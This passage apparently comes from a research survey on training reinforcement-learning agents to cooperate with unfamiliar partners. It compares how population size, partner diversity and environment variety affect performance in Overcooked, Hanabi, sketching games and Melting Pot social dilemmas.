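Going from two agents to five raised scores with partners from other runs of the same method by 3.83, 1.38 and 3.19 points, in the order of the columns. Scores with the 40 self-play agents rose more, by 4.67, 1.76 and 5.17 points, according to Hui and colleagues' table, although their text reports the first set of gains for this test.

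Going from five agents to eight had a smaller and less consistent effect. Scores with the self-play agents rose for all three methods, by 1.48, 1.64 and 0.04, but scores with other runs of the same method fell for two of them. With only four runs per method, most of these changes are within the reported error. At fifteen agents, every score was lower than at eight. The drop was clearest for the maximum-entropy method, which lost 4.2 points with other runs and ended below its score for a population of two.

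Hui and colleagues suggest that each method has a best population size, but less practice with each partner could explain the fall in performance equally well. All models trained for 500 epochs with the same batch size and the same amount of stored experience, so the main agent spent about half its practice with each partner in a population of two, but only a fifteenth in a population of fifteen. The modules also had to share their training. ScaPT's penalty may be a further cause because it is a sum over the other modules. With the same α, it has 1 term for a population of two and 14 for a population of fifteen, and the extra terms might push the modules towards bad moves. Training the population of fifteen for longer, and with a smaller α, would help distinguish these explanations.

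Because the number of epochs was fixed, the gain from increasing the population from two to five probably did not come from extra practice for the main agent. Training time and memory still grew with population size, though more slowly than with separate networks. Sharing a network also seems to do little harm. In the two-player game, Hui and colleagues found that the maximum-entropy method did about equally well with unseen partners whether it used shared or separate networks.

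The other comparison holds memory constant. On the server described above, ScaPT scored about 11 in both tests, while the earlier methods, limited to one agent each, scored between 4 and 7. This shows that sharing a network is useful when memory is limited, but it is a poor test of population size, because a method that works by making agents differ from one another can't do so with only one agent.

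In Hui and colleagues' one-round game with 50 actions, the benefit of a larger population depended on the training method. Larger populations helped ScaPT, but the earlier population methods still did poorly with them. At any fixed population size, all the methods did worse as the number of actions grew.

### Drawing for strangers

Kim studied a communication game in which a sender sees an image and draws a sketch with 20 straight strokes. A receiver sees the sketch and ten candidate images, one from each of ten classes, and has to pick the right class. The sender and receiver see different images of the same class, such as two different handwritten sevens, so the sketch has to convey the class rather than the exact image. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

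Every agent has one network for drawing and another for interpreting sketches. In a group of N agents, any sender can train with any receiver. For each group size, Kim trained 16 groups separately and then paired senders from one group with receivers from another. This is cross-play between populations, as in McKee and colleagues' experiment.

Kim fixed the level of skill rather than the amount of training, stopping training once agents reached a set accuracy with members of their own group on images they had not trained on. The table shows this target and the average accuracy with strangers.

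| Images | Target within the group | Strangers, one agent | Strangers, largest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 22.9% | 89.8% (N = 256) |
| Small photographs of objects | 60% | 15.7% | 46.0% (N = 64) |

A single agent that drew for itself reached the target with sketches that strangers could barely read. In the largest groups, the accuracy gap between strangers and group members shrank by 93% for digits and 68% for photographs. Because groups of every size had the same accuracy with their own members, the improvement with strangers cannot come from greater general skill. The Elo ratings from Capture the Flag could not rule out that explanation.

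Total training under this rule still grew roughly in proportion to group size, so the group of 256 used far more computing than the single agent. Each agent got about the same amount of training whatever the size of its group, much as in McKee and colleagues' experiment. Kim points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of group size. If agents had to learn a separate code for each partner, total training should have grown faster than it did.

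Longer training or a bigger network probably could not replace the extra partners. Kim repeated the experiment with looser and stricter targets (80% and 99% for digits, 50% and 70% for photographs) in groups of up to 32, and larger groups still did better with strangers. Making a single agent's networks more than four times as large did not help. However, Kim did not give a single agent the same total amount of training as a large group.

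Kim also measured how differently two agents drew the same image and how differently two receivers interpreted a sketch. As groups grew, agents within a group became more different from one another, while agents from separate groups became more alike. In the largest groups, two agents from the same group differed about as much as two from separate groups. McKee and colleagues had also found that behavioural diversity rises with population size, but that measure does not capture the growing similarity between groups. Diversity within a group is useful here because the group comes to include the kinds of drawing that strangers use.

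Separate groups probably become alike because a sketch can resemble the thing it stands for. Kim produced reference sketches by training a network, without a receiver, only to make drawings that looked like the images. Larger groups made sketches that were closer to these references. Individual agents whose sketches were closer also tended to do better with strangers, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.74 in magnitude. These correlations pool agents from groups of all sizes, so they do not prove that resemblance caused the improvement. Even in the largest groups, the sketches still looked highly abstract to humans.

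Accuracy with unseen partners rose much more slowly when Kim trained one receiver with many senders, or one sender with many receivers, than when there were many of both. Kim's explanation is that the many agents can all adapt to the habits of the single one. Best-response training also pairs one main agent with many partners, but those partners are frozen, so they cannot adapt to it.

### Why size alone did little for symbolic languages

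Earlier experiments with agents that communicated in symbols found little benefit from larger groups. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained speakers to describe images in ten-word messages, using a vocabulary of 20 meaningless words. A listener then had to pick the right image out of 1,024. The table gives accuracy on new images, with speakers and listeners from the same population.

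| Training | Faces | General photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| Population of 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| Population of 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |

The second row controls for compute, since training ten pairs separately and keeping the best one takes about as much compute as training ten pairs together. Compared with that best pair, the population of ten pairs was 0.3 percentage points more accurate on faces and 1.8 points less accurate on general photographs. Populations did better when Chaabouni and colleagues had speakers regularly imitate the most successful speaker among them. With 50 pairs, accuracy on faces then rose to 92.8%.

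Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, found no benefit from larger populations in a simpler game, where the speaker describes an object with four attributes and the listener reconstructs it. As populations grew, four measures of the quality of the language stayed flat or got worse. When agents learned at different speeds, however, going from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each made the speakers' messages much more alike, and similar objects got more similar messages. But even these large populations did no better than the best single speaker-listener pair with tuned relative learning speeds, and tuning a pair takes much less computation than training a large population.

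These findings do not contradict Kim's, because the tests were different. Chaabouni et al. and Rita et al. tested whether a language works for new objects or has a regular structure, but neither tested agents with partners from a separately trained population. A population can share a language that does well on these tests but that agents outside the population cannot understand. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* also leaves open whether agents can communicate with partners from a separately trained population.

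That 2026 paper reports that agents in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 communicated successfully 99.0%, 97.4% and 95.9% of the time, but only with members of their own population.

The medium probably matters as well. The meanings of words are arbitrary conventions, like keeping left or right in the corridor. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ equally good ways to match 20 words to 20 meanings, and two separate groups have no reason to settle on the same one, however large they are. Sketches give the groups a shared reference, because some drawings of a seven look more like a seven than others do.

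Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, offer another explanation, based on how the receivers learn. When a receiver trains with many senders, its best strategy is to interpret each message as if it came from a sender picked at random. It can understand every sender perfectly even if each has its own language, provided that no two senders use the same message for different things, so the senders don't need to agree on a language. Michel and colleagues show that, once training has settled, the population maximises an objective of the same form whatever its size.

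Their remedy is to train each receiver only on messages from its own sender, while still rewarding senders for being understood by other receivers. A sender then has to use messages that the others already understand. They tested this with 20 agents in a ring, where each agent trained only with itself and its two neighbours. When agents were paired with others from elsewhere in the ring, accuracy on photographs was 5% after ordinary training and 96% after the new training. In a game with abstract objects, it rose from 8% to 40%. In a separate test where all agents trained together, larger populations developed more regular languages, but only with the new training.

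Kim's groups used ordinary training, in which receivers adapt to every sender, and still benefited from size. Receiver adaptation therefore cannot fully explain the earlier flat results. Repeating Kim's experiment with words instead of strokes could separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the test.

### How quickly the gains run out

The gains ended at different points in the three experiments. In Overcooked, the third and fourth partners accounted for most of the visible improvement. In five-player Hanabi, the score with the 40 self-play agents, averaged across the three methods, rose by 3.9 points as the training population grew from two agents to five and by 1.1 from five to eight, then fell by 1.8 at fifteen. In the drawing game, each doubling of the group added an average of 8 percentage points for digits and 5 for photographs. But each doubling also roughly doubled the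 total training, so the gain per unit of training shrank.

One plausible reason for the difference is how much each new agent adds. The language model's cooks were designed to differ, and the kitchen had only a handful of jobs, so a few cooks covered most of what the test partners left undone. Kim's agents differed only through chance in their starting weights and training, and a seven can be drawn in many ways. The studies also controlled training differently. Kim increased training as the group grew, while Hui and colleagues divided a fixed amount of practice among more partners, which could by itself turn a slow rise in performance into a fall.

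All of these games are highly interactive, because the right action depends on what the partner does or understands, so we cannot use them to test whether population size matters less in games with weaker interaction. Even when interaction is strong, larger populations don't always help. In the 50-action game, where a player's reward depends entirely on matching the other's choice, they helped ScaPT but not the earlier methods.

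## Changing the partners or the environments instead of the number of partners

A pool of eight training partners may contain eight ways of playing a game or only one. If variety prepares an agent for unseen partners, a few well-chosen partners could help more than many similar ones, and training in varied environments might even make extra partners unnecessary. Experiments in Overcooked and smaller games support both ideas to some extent. But a pool's variety is much harder to measure than its size, and in one experiment the most varied pool produced the worst agent.

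### Why separate training runs produce near-copies

Different random seeds do not sample conventions evenly, because training tends to find whichever convention pays off most often while the players still act more or less at random. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) illustrates this with a game called Blind Bandits, in which two players each go left or right k times without seeing the other's moves. They earn a reward S if the first player starts with left and the second ends with left, whatever they do in between. They earn a reward G if the first player starts with right, the second ends with right and every other move is left.

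With k = 3, players who move at random earn S in a quarter of games and G in one game out of 64. Early in training, the first player therefore earns an average of S/2 by starting with left and G/32 by starting with right. Unless G is more than 16 times as large as S, training pushes the first player towards left. A hundred self-play runs would then probably produce a hundred agents that play for S, which could all cooperate with one another but not with a partner who plays for G.

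In Overcooked, *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) also trained five pairs of cooks without any bonus for variety, and the pairs learned similar routines in which one cook passed three onions and then a plate, and the other filled the pot and delivered the soup. Partners can overlap a lot even when they are deliberately varied. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* trained ten partners per kitchen, each with its own random changes to the reward, and grouped them by how well they scored together. In the Large Room layout, the ten partners formed only three groups.

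### Rewarding different actions

One remedy is to pay the population a bonus for variety. TrajeDi, which Lupu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains n partners together with one best-response agent, BR. According to *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026), training maximises

J(BR) + α·JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) + Σᵢ [ J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ) ]

J with a single policy is the self-play return. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the partners' trajectories (the sequences of states and actions they produce), and α sets its weight. Sarkar and colleagues point out a tension in this design. The partners learn alongside an agent that must cooperate with all of them, which indirectly makes them compatible with one another.

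Zhao and colleagues' maximum-entropy training pays an agent extra for actions that the population as a whole rarely takes. The reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R − α·log π̄(a | s)

where π̄ is the average of all the agents' action probabilities. On average, the bonus is proportional to the entropy of π̄, which has two parts:

H(π̄) = average of H(πᵢ) + JSD(π₁, …, πₙ)

Here JSD measures how much the agents' action probabilities differ from one another in a single state. The other part of the bonus measures how random each agent's own actions are, so agents can also earn it by acting randomly.

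Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that the entropy bonus made the cooks act partly at random. In Counter Circuit, the entropy of the population rose from 0.988 without a bonus to 1.791 with α = 0.04. Overcooked has six actions, so the highest possible value is ln 6, or 1.792. Averaged across the population, the cooks were therefore choosing almost evenly among all six actions in nearly every state. If each of the five cooks always chose the same action in a given state, the entropy could reach at most ln 5, or 1.61, so at least some of it came from randomness.

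At suitable settings, a learner trained with five maximum-entropy agents outscored one trained by fictitious co-play with ten, in all five kitchens, when the partner was a model of human play. (Both pools also included earlier checkpoints.) Doubling the fictitious co-play pool from five agents to ten raised scores, but by less than switching to the maximum-entropy method with five. Variety alone did not explain the gain, because Zhao and colleagues also made the learner practise more often with the partners it did badly with, and scores fell when they removed either this feature or the entropy bonus.

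They then tested the agents with people recruited online. On average across the five kitchens, the maximum-entropy agent scored higher than agents trained with fictitious co-play or TrajeDi, and about as high as two people playing together.

A more basic weakness of a bonus for different actions is that those actions can serve the same strategy. In Blind Bandits, agents can vary their middle moves and still play for S. Sarkar and colleagues trained pairs of agents in this game with ADAP, which rewards different action probabilities in the same state. In ten runs, both agents almost always played for S. The researchers expect TrajeDi to give the same result, because many sequences of moves lead to S and only one leads to G.

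A pool with high average diversity can also contain near-duplicate agents. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence in pools of eight agents. In Forced Coordination, the maximum-entropy pool scored 0.200 as a whole, but its two most similar agents scored 0.005, so they behaved almost identically.

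### Rewarding incompatibility

A stricter test of whether two partners differ is to have them play together and see if they fail. Two cooks who take different routes to the onions still make soup, but they don't if each leaves the same job to the other. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) formalizes this test. If replacing one partner with another lowers an agent's return by more than a fraction ε, the two partners' policies must differ by more than ε.

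LIPO, which Charakorn and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains partners to score well with copies of themselves and badly with one another. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that training them all at once can be unstable. CoMeDi, by Sarkar and colleagues, instead adds partners one at a time and freezes the earlier ones. Each new partner learns to do badly with whichever earlier partner it is most compatible with.

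Sarkar and colleagues justify this by scoring a pool on how well its best-matching member does with each stranger. Adding a partner πₙ raises that score by at least

p(πₙ) · [ J(πₙ, πₙ) − max J(πₙ, π*) ]

where p(πₙ) is the probability that a stranger plays like πₙ, and π* ranges over the partners already in the pool. If one of them already plays as well with πₙ as πₙ does with its own copy, the guaranteed improvement is zero. In Blind Bandits, this approach finds the convention that other methods miss. Once the first agent plays for S, a second agent that also plays for S gains nothing after the subtraction, while one that plays for G keeps its whole reward. The second agent consistently learned to play for G.

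Because training ignores p(πₙ), it can produce partners that are incompatible with the rest of the pool in ways no stranger would be. Sarkar and colleagues call the typical trick a handshake. For example, a cook starts the game by leaving a plate in an odd place. If its partner picks up the plate, as its own copy would, the two cook normally. Otherwise, the cook sabotages the game, for instance by standing still until the end. This cook scores well with its copy and terribly with everyone else, which is what the objective rewards, even though it may cook the same way they do. In Hanabi, partners trained for incompatibility deliberately play unplayable cards to end the game early.

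CoMeDi discourages sabotage with mixed-play. For a random number of steps, each player's action comes at random from either the new partner or π*, and from then on the new partner plays with its own copy. Only the second phase counts for training. A missed handshake may now come just before ordinary cooperation, so giving up on the game costs reward. The full objective is

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α·J(πₙ, π*) + β·J_M(πₙ, π*)

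where J_M is the return in the second phase of mixed-play.

Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five squares. Each must move twice, by one or two squares each time, and they score best by landing on the same square. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so it serves no purpose except sabotage. The maximum score is 2.

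| Weight of mixed-play (β) | Score with own copy | Score with the first partner | Games with the first partner in which someone stepped off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% |

Without mixed-play, the new partner looks most different from the first, but part of the difference is sabotage. At β = 1, the new partner plays perfectly with the first in 24% of games, so it has partly returned to the old convention.

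In Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues built three pools of eight partners, one with ADAP, one by training for incompatibility alone and one with CoMeDi. They trained one agent on each pool and had 25 people play with all three and with a self-play agent. In Coordination Ring, people served an average of 3.68 soups per game with the CoMeDi agent, 2.48 with the incompatibility agent, 2.24 with the ADAP agent and 2.08 with the self-play agent. With an expert human partner, they averaged 3.25. Changing the partners from ADAP's to CoMeDi's therefore raised the score by 64%, with the number of partners fixed at eight.

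Some of this gain may come from greater skill at the task. When paired with a copy of itself, the CoMeDi agent served 5.36 soups, compared with 3.06 for incompatibility alone and 1.90 for ADAP. CoMeDi's pool of partners was also both more varied and more capable than ADAP's. Its weakest partner served 4.92 soups, while ADAP's weakest served none.

Eight partners may also have been more than necessary for this kitchen. Sarkar and colleagues checked which of the eight conventions each person's play resembled. Of the situations with a clear match, half matched the first convention, which came from plain self-play, a quarter matched the third, and 15% matched the eighth. Three conventions hardly ever appeared, and 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first.

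### Partners that need different responses

BRDiv, from *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022), looks for partners that call for different responses. It trains a separate best response, BRₖ, for each partner πₖ. In the version that *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* describes, each partner maximises

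2·J(πₖ, πₖ) − 0.5·Σ J(πₖ, BRⱼ), summed over every j other than k

A partner scores badly if some other partner's best response already works well with it.

This is close to searching for a coverage set, but the two can favor different pools of partners. Rahman and colleagues give an example in which strangers may head for any of four corners of a grid, and each corner needs its own response. Under LIPO's objective, a pool with one partner for each corner scores 36 − 48α, where α is the weight on incompatibility. A pool with two partners for corner A and two for corner B scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. BRDiv's objective also gives the pool with duplicates a higher score. An agent trained with that pool would get no practice at the other two corners.

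A designer who knows the game well can specify the partners directly instead of searching for them. Teiletche and colleagues did this by having a language model write cooks that specialise in different jobs.

### The most diverse pool, and the worst results

Hedayatian and colleagues found that the most varied pool of partners did not produce the best agent in six Overcooked kitchens, which suggests that variety is not what makes a training pool effective. They built their pool with quality-diversity search, which looks for the best team it can find for each kind of behaviour. They classified teams by the number of onions they picked up, dishes they picked up and ingredients they put in the pot. Ten levels for each count gave a grid of 1,000 cells to fill, and the search tested 25,000 candidate teams.

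For comparison, they took pools of 36 agents from four earlier methods: fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy training, TrajeDi and HSP, which gives each partner random rewards for sub-tasks such as picking up a dish. They trained one agent on each pool, with three seeds, and tested it with unseen partners from a public benchmark. The table gives averages over the six kitchens.

| Pool | Variance in skill | Spread of sub-tasks | Loss from swapping partners | Score with unseen partners |
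| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious co-play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Maximum entropy | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Quality diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The spread of sub-tasks measures how widely the teams' counts of completed sub-tasks vary, on a logarithmic scale. The quality-diversity pool had the widest spread and the lowest score. Across the five pools, the rank correlation between spread and score was −0.4.

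Hedayatian and colleagues propose that training partners help only if the learner can infer from their actions how they will behave. To test this, they had each agent switch training partners halfway through an episode and compared its return with that from a full episode with the first partner. An agent that has inferred how its first partner behaves should do worse after the switch. The HSP agent's return fell by 32.81 points, but the quality-diversity agent's rose slightly, which suggests that it played the same way with every partner. The rank correlation between the drop in return and the score with unseen partners was 0.7.

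This is plausible, and it fits Weis and colleagues' finding that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depended on inferring the opponent's type. But there are only five pools, and two unrelated rankings of five items show a correlation of at least 0.7, in either direction, about 23% of the time. The loss is also measured in points, so an agent that earns more can lose more from a swap, whether or not it models its partner.

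The quality-diversity pool differed from the others in more than variety. Hedayatian and colleagues made all its agents by adjusting the last layer of a single pre-trained network, and the agents' skill varied far less than in any other pool. The other pools included weak partners, some of them early checkpoints, and training with weak partners may help a learner work with unskilled partners it hasn't met. If the quality-diversity learner trained with several hundred teams from the grid, it also had much less practice with each one than the learners with pools of 36. HSP had an advantage in the test because the benchmark's partners, like HSP's own, had trained with random rewards for sub-tasks.

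Hedayatian and colleagues did not compare population sizes, so these results don't contradict the benefit of larger populations. They do weaken one explanation for it, that larger populations prepare agents better because they are more diverse. McKee and colleagues found that expected action variation, one measure of diversity, rises with population size. That measure also counts trivial differences, but counts of completed sub-tasks, which exclude them, did not predict performance either. A higher diversity score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that a pool will train a better agent.

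The four older methods also show how much a pool's composition can matter at a fixed size. Each pool had 36 agents, but scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. TrajeDi and maximum-entropy training both did better than fictitious co-play on a benchmark that their designers had not chosen. The differences may be partly chance, since there were only three seeds.

### One agent in many kitchens

McKee and colleagues found that self-play on many levels helps agents cope with new levels. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, asked whether it also helps them cope with new partners. They train a single agent rather than a population. The agent plays with a copy of itself, in a different environment m each time, and maximises the average of J(π, π; m) over environments.

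The first test was in a small grid world. Two agents start on opposite sides and earn points for as long as they stand on different green squares. In a fixed layout, self-play agents learn a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down". If the squares and starting positions change every episode, no such rule works for long, so an agent has to learn something more general, such as taking the square its partner is not heading for. With partners from other runs, agents trained on changing layouts scored 0.931 on the fixed layout, which they had never seen. A player that always responded perfectly would score 0.955. Fictitious co-play and ordinary self-play scored significantly lower, although both had trained on the fixed layout.

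Varied environments did not entirely remove the problem of conventions. When Jha and colleagues added a second pair of squares, doubling the ways to succeed from two to four, the score fell to 0.404, which was still better than fictitious co-play (0.251) and ordinary self-play (0.083).

Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens for the game Overcooked. They trained every method for 3 billion steps. Their own method trained only in generated kitchens, while the rival methods trained separately in each of the five standard kitchens. Their method still had the highest average cross-play score in the standard kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, fictitious co-play scored zero.

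One likely reason that training in new kitchens prepares an agent for new partners is that both put the agent in unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues had traced most of the difficulty with new partners in Overcooked to states that agents had never seen in training. An agent that has trained in a huge number of kitchens has seen onions, plates and partners in almost every position, so a new partner's odd habits are less likely to confuse it. Memory also matters. When Jha and colleagues removed the recurrent part of the network, which lets an agent use what happened earlier in the episode, agents in the grid world never reached a positive reward.

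Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. Their agent scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play, again without having trained in either kitchen. It scored lower than E3T, which did train there. E3T uses self-play with random actions mixed into the partner's behaviour, and a network that predicts what the partner will do. The two best methods in this study therefore did not use a population of partners. People rated the agents trained across kitchens higher than E3T despite the lower scores, perhaps because those agents bumped into them less often.

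### Varying both kitchens and partners

Jha and colleagues' first attempt to vary both partners and kitchens did badly, although combining the two should help more than either alone. They trained an agent across kitchens with an E3T-style partner that acted at random half of the time. The agent's cross-play score in the standard kitchens was 28, compared with 131 for the agent trained without the random partner. It was also earning only half as much reward as that agent at the same point in training. Jha and colleagues suspect that the combination needs a larger network and longer training.

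Zhang and colleagues succeeded with a different design. They first trained partners by self-play across generated kitchens, using only six training runs and saving copies from early, middle and late in each run. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent with them, again across generated kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does.

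In a simple foraging game, two agents must go to the same one of two goals. An agent trained by self-play across varied environments did well with new goal positions as long as its partner was familiar. When the partner was new too, it earned about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent. Training across varied environments had not stopped separate runs from forming different conventions. The same was true in Overcooked, where some of the six partners tended to go round the Coordination Ring layout clockwise and others anticlockwise.

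The new agent had not trained in any of the five standard kitchens, but its average cross-play score there was higher than those of fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy training and CoMeDi, which had all trained in each kitchen separately. It also scored higher than self-play across kitchens, both there and in 100 new kitchens. In tests with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than every other agent tested, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Those other agents did not include E3T, which had the highest scores with people in Jha and colleagues' study.

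Zhang and colleagues' pool was also the least diverse of the four they measured. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged 0.299 over the standard kitchens, compared with 0.309 for fictitious co-play, 0.336 for maximum-entropy training and 0.429 for CoMeDi. As in Hedayatian and colleagues' experiment, the ranking by diversity did not match the ranking by results, although here the agents had not all trained in the same kitchens.

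Hedayatian and colleagues' explanation fits better with what the agent learned about its partners. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the agent's internal state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and their accuracy improved as the episode went on. They could not do this with an agent trained by self-play across kitchens. The first agent also used this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it held an onion near a pot that needed two more onions, while a pot further away needed only one. It used the nearer pot and left the last onion to its partner when the partner was skilled, but tended to walk to the further pot and complete that soup itself when the partner was less skilled.

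The comparison with self-play across kitchens does not isolate the effect of adding partners, because the method also added a prediction task, and cross-play scores dropped clearly without it. Total training also differed. If each partner trained for as long as the final agent, the procedure took about 21 billion steps, compared with 3 billion for one self-play agent.

### When a larger pool is still useful

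Agents evidently do not need a large training population to cooperate well with strangers in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues achieved this with six training runs, and E3T played well with people without training on a pool of partners. But neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jha and colleagues varied the number of partners, so sixty runs across many kitchens might still be better than six.

In a single kitchen, adding training partners can keep improving performance even when the pool is already large. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation* tested agents trained with pools of 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit, using 25 held-out partners. Scores rose with pool size for an ordinary best-response agent, and rose more for an agent that identified which group of training partners a new partner resembled and then used a policy trained for that group. Each training partner had its own random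 reward, so adding one was more likely to introduce new behaviour than adding a partner that differed only in its random seed.

A signalling game from the same paper suggests why the ordinary agent gained less. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four signals, and the other guesses the number or passes. The guesser learns the right answer after each of 16 rounds. A guesser with a good memory could work out any of the 24 ways to match signals to numbers within a few rounds, including ones it had never encountered. Yet as the pool of partners grew, the ordinary agent settled on a fixed policy, probably because the greater variety made adapting harder to learn.

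Varying the environment may also work less well outside games like Overcooked. Hanabi, for example, has no layout to vary. The nearest equivalent is the random relabelling in Other-Play, which gives agents no practice with partners who interpret the same hint differently.

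## Games in which interests partly conflict

In Overcooked and Hanabi, all players receive the same reward, so an agent that scores well with strangers has also helped them. In a mixed-motive game, an agent may score well by exploiting strangers. It may also score badly because it cooperated with strangers who exploited it, or raise its own return while lowering the group's. Researchers therefore have to decide whose rewards to count before they can say whether a larger training population helps. Most experiments with mixed-motive games have changed the mix of co-players rather than their number.

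### Scoring well by exploiting strangers

Three tests in *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) illustrate the problem. In each, one trained agent joins seven unfamiliar players who nearly always make the same choice. The table shows the payoffs from one encounter under the agent's best policy, with the payoffs from its other option in brackets.

| Game | Unfamiliar players | Agent's best policy | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
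| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | 4 (3) | 0 (3) |
| Chicken | Back down | Be aggressive | 5 (3) | 2 (3) |
| Stag Hunt | Hunt stag | Hunt stag | 4 (2) | 4 (0) |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best policy raises the agent's score by 1 point and lowers its co-player's by 3. In Chicken, the best policy also lowers the co-player's score, but the pair's total rises from 6 to 7. Stag Hunt is the only one of the three games in which a high score means that the agent cooperated.

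A fourth test uses Cleanup, where players eat apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Three trained agents join four players who always clean and never eat. The trained agents score best if they stay in the orchard and leave the cleaning to the others.

An agent that trains for its own reward among unconditional cooperators should learn to exploit them, and adding more such cooperators would only reinforce that behavior. Whether this exploitation counts as success with unseen co-players depends on what the designer wants.

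### A Stag Hunt with the wrong mix

Even a designer who cares only about the agent's own reward may gain nothing from more training partners. In Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt stag earn 4 each, a player who hunts stag alone earns 0, and a player who hunts hare earns 2 whatever the other does. If a share p of co-players hunt stag, hunting stag earns 4p on average, so it is the better choice only if p is above one half.

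Suppose 70% of the available training partners hunt stag. The agent trains with K partners picked at random from the whole pool and learns whichever choice earns more with that group. It then plays once with each stranger it meets and must choose before seeing what the stranger does.

| Training partners (K) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the agent learns to hunt stag | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
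| Average payoff if 70% of strangers hunt stag | 2.56 | 2.63 | 2.72 | 2.76 |
| Average payoff if 30% of strangers hunt stag | 1.44 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.24 |

If the unseen co-players resemble the training partners, a larger training pool helps a little. If most unseen co-players hunt hare, a larger pool makes the agent perform worse, because the agent becomes more likely to learn the wrong choice. Always hunting hare would have earned the agent 2.

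Even though its proportions are wrong, a larger pool can still help an agent that sees what its co-player is doing before it commits. Such an agent could hunt stag with stag hunters and hare with everyone else, for an average payoff of 2.6 when 30% of strangers hunt stag. To learn this, it needs both kinds of partner in training. A pool of three contains both kinds 63% of the time, and a pool of nine does 96% of the time.

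A population can also become less diverse during training. As in the corridor, members that learn together can all settle on the same choice, however many there are.

### Melting Pot: mixing trained agents with strangers

The main tests of this kind come from Melting Pot, the suite that also contains the "in the Matrix" games. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, describe the procedure. A research team trains a group of agents, called the focal population, and may practise in the game as much as it likes. The test then puts these agents into the same game with a background population, whose members they have never met. The score is

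(1/m) · Σ E[Rᵢ], summed over the m focal players

where Rᵢ is player i's return. The background players' returns do not count.

In visitor mode, focal players are the minority, so the test often measures whether a newcomer can pick up local conventions. In resident mode, they are the majority, and the test usually measures whether they keep cooperating when a few outsiders are present. Another test, universalization, makes every player a copy of one focal agent, which exposes agents that rely on someone else to do a particular job.

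Leibo and colleagues made the background players by training agents with special rewards for chosen events, and sometimes joined the resulting behaviours with short Python scripts. One of these agents cleans the river in Cleanup only if other players are cleaning. The first version of the suite had about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 games and added games in which players have different roles.

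Neither team varied population size within a game. Leibo and colleagues trained as many agents as the game had players. Agapiou and colleagues mostly did the same, but trained four or five agents for some two-player games. Comparing their large and small populations would therefore also mean comparing different games.

The published scores can be misleading. Both teams rescaled them so that 0 usually stands for an agent that acts at random and 1 for an agent trained directly on the test scenario. In a game called Coins, random play does so badly that every other method looks good on this scale, but when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

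### Why training for the group made agents less robust

Leibo and colleagues trained self-interested and prosocial agents with each of three algorithms. The self-interested agents maximised their own reward, while the prosocial agents shared rewards during training and maximised the group's average. On average, the prosocial agents scored lower with unfamiliar co-players, although one might expect them to do better in games where selfishness hurts everyone.

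Stag Hunt was one of the clearest cases. With two of the algorithms, prosocial agents did about as well in training as self-interested ones but came closer to random play in the tests. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. These agents had trained only with other cooperators, and enlarging the pool with more agents trained for the group's reward would not have added any defectors.

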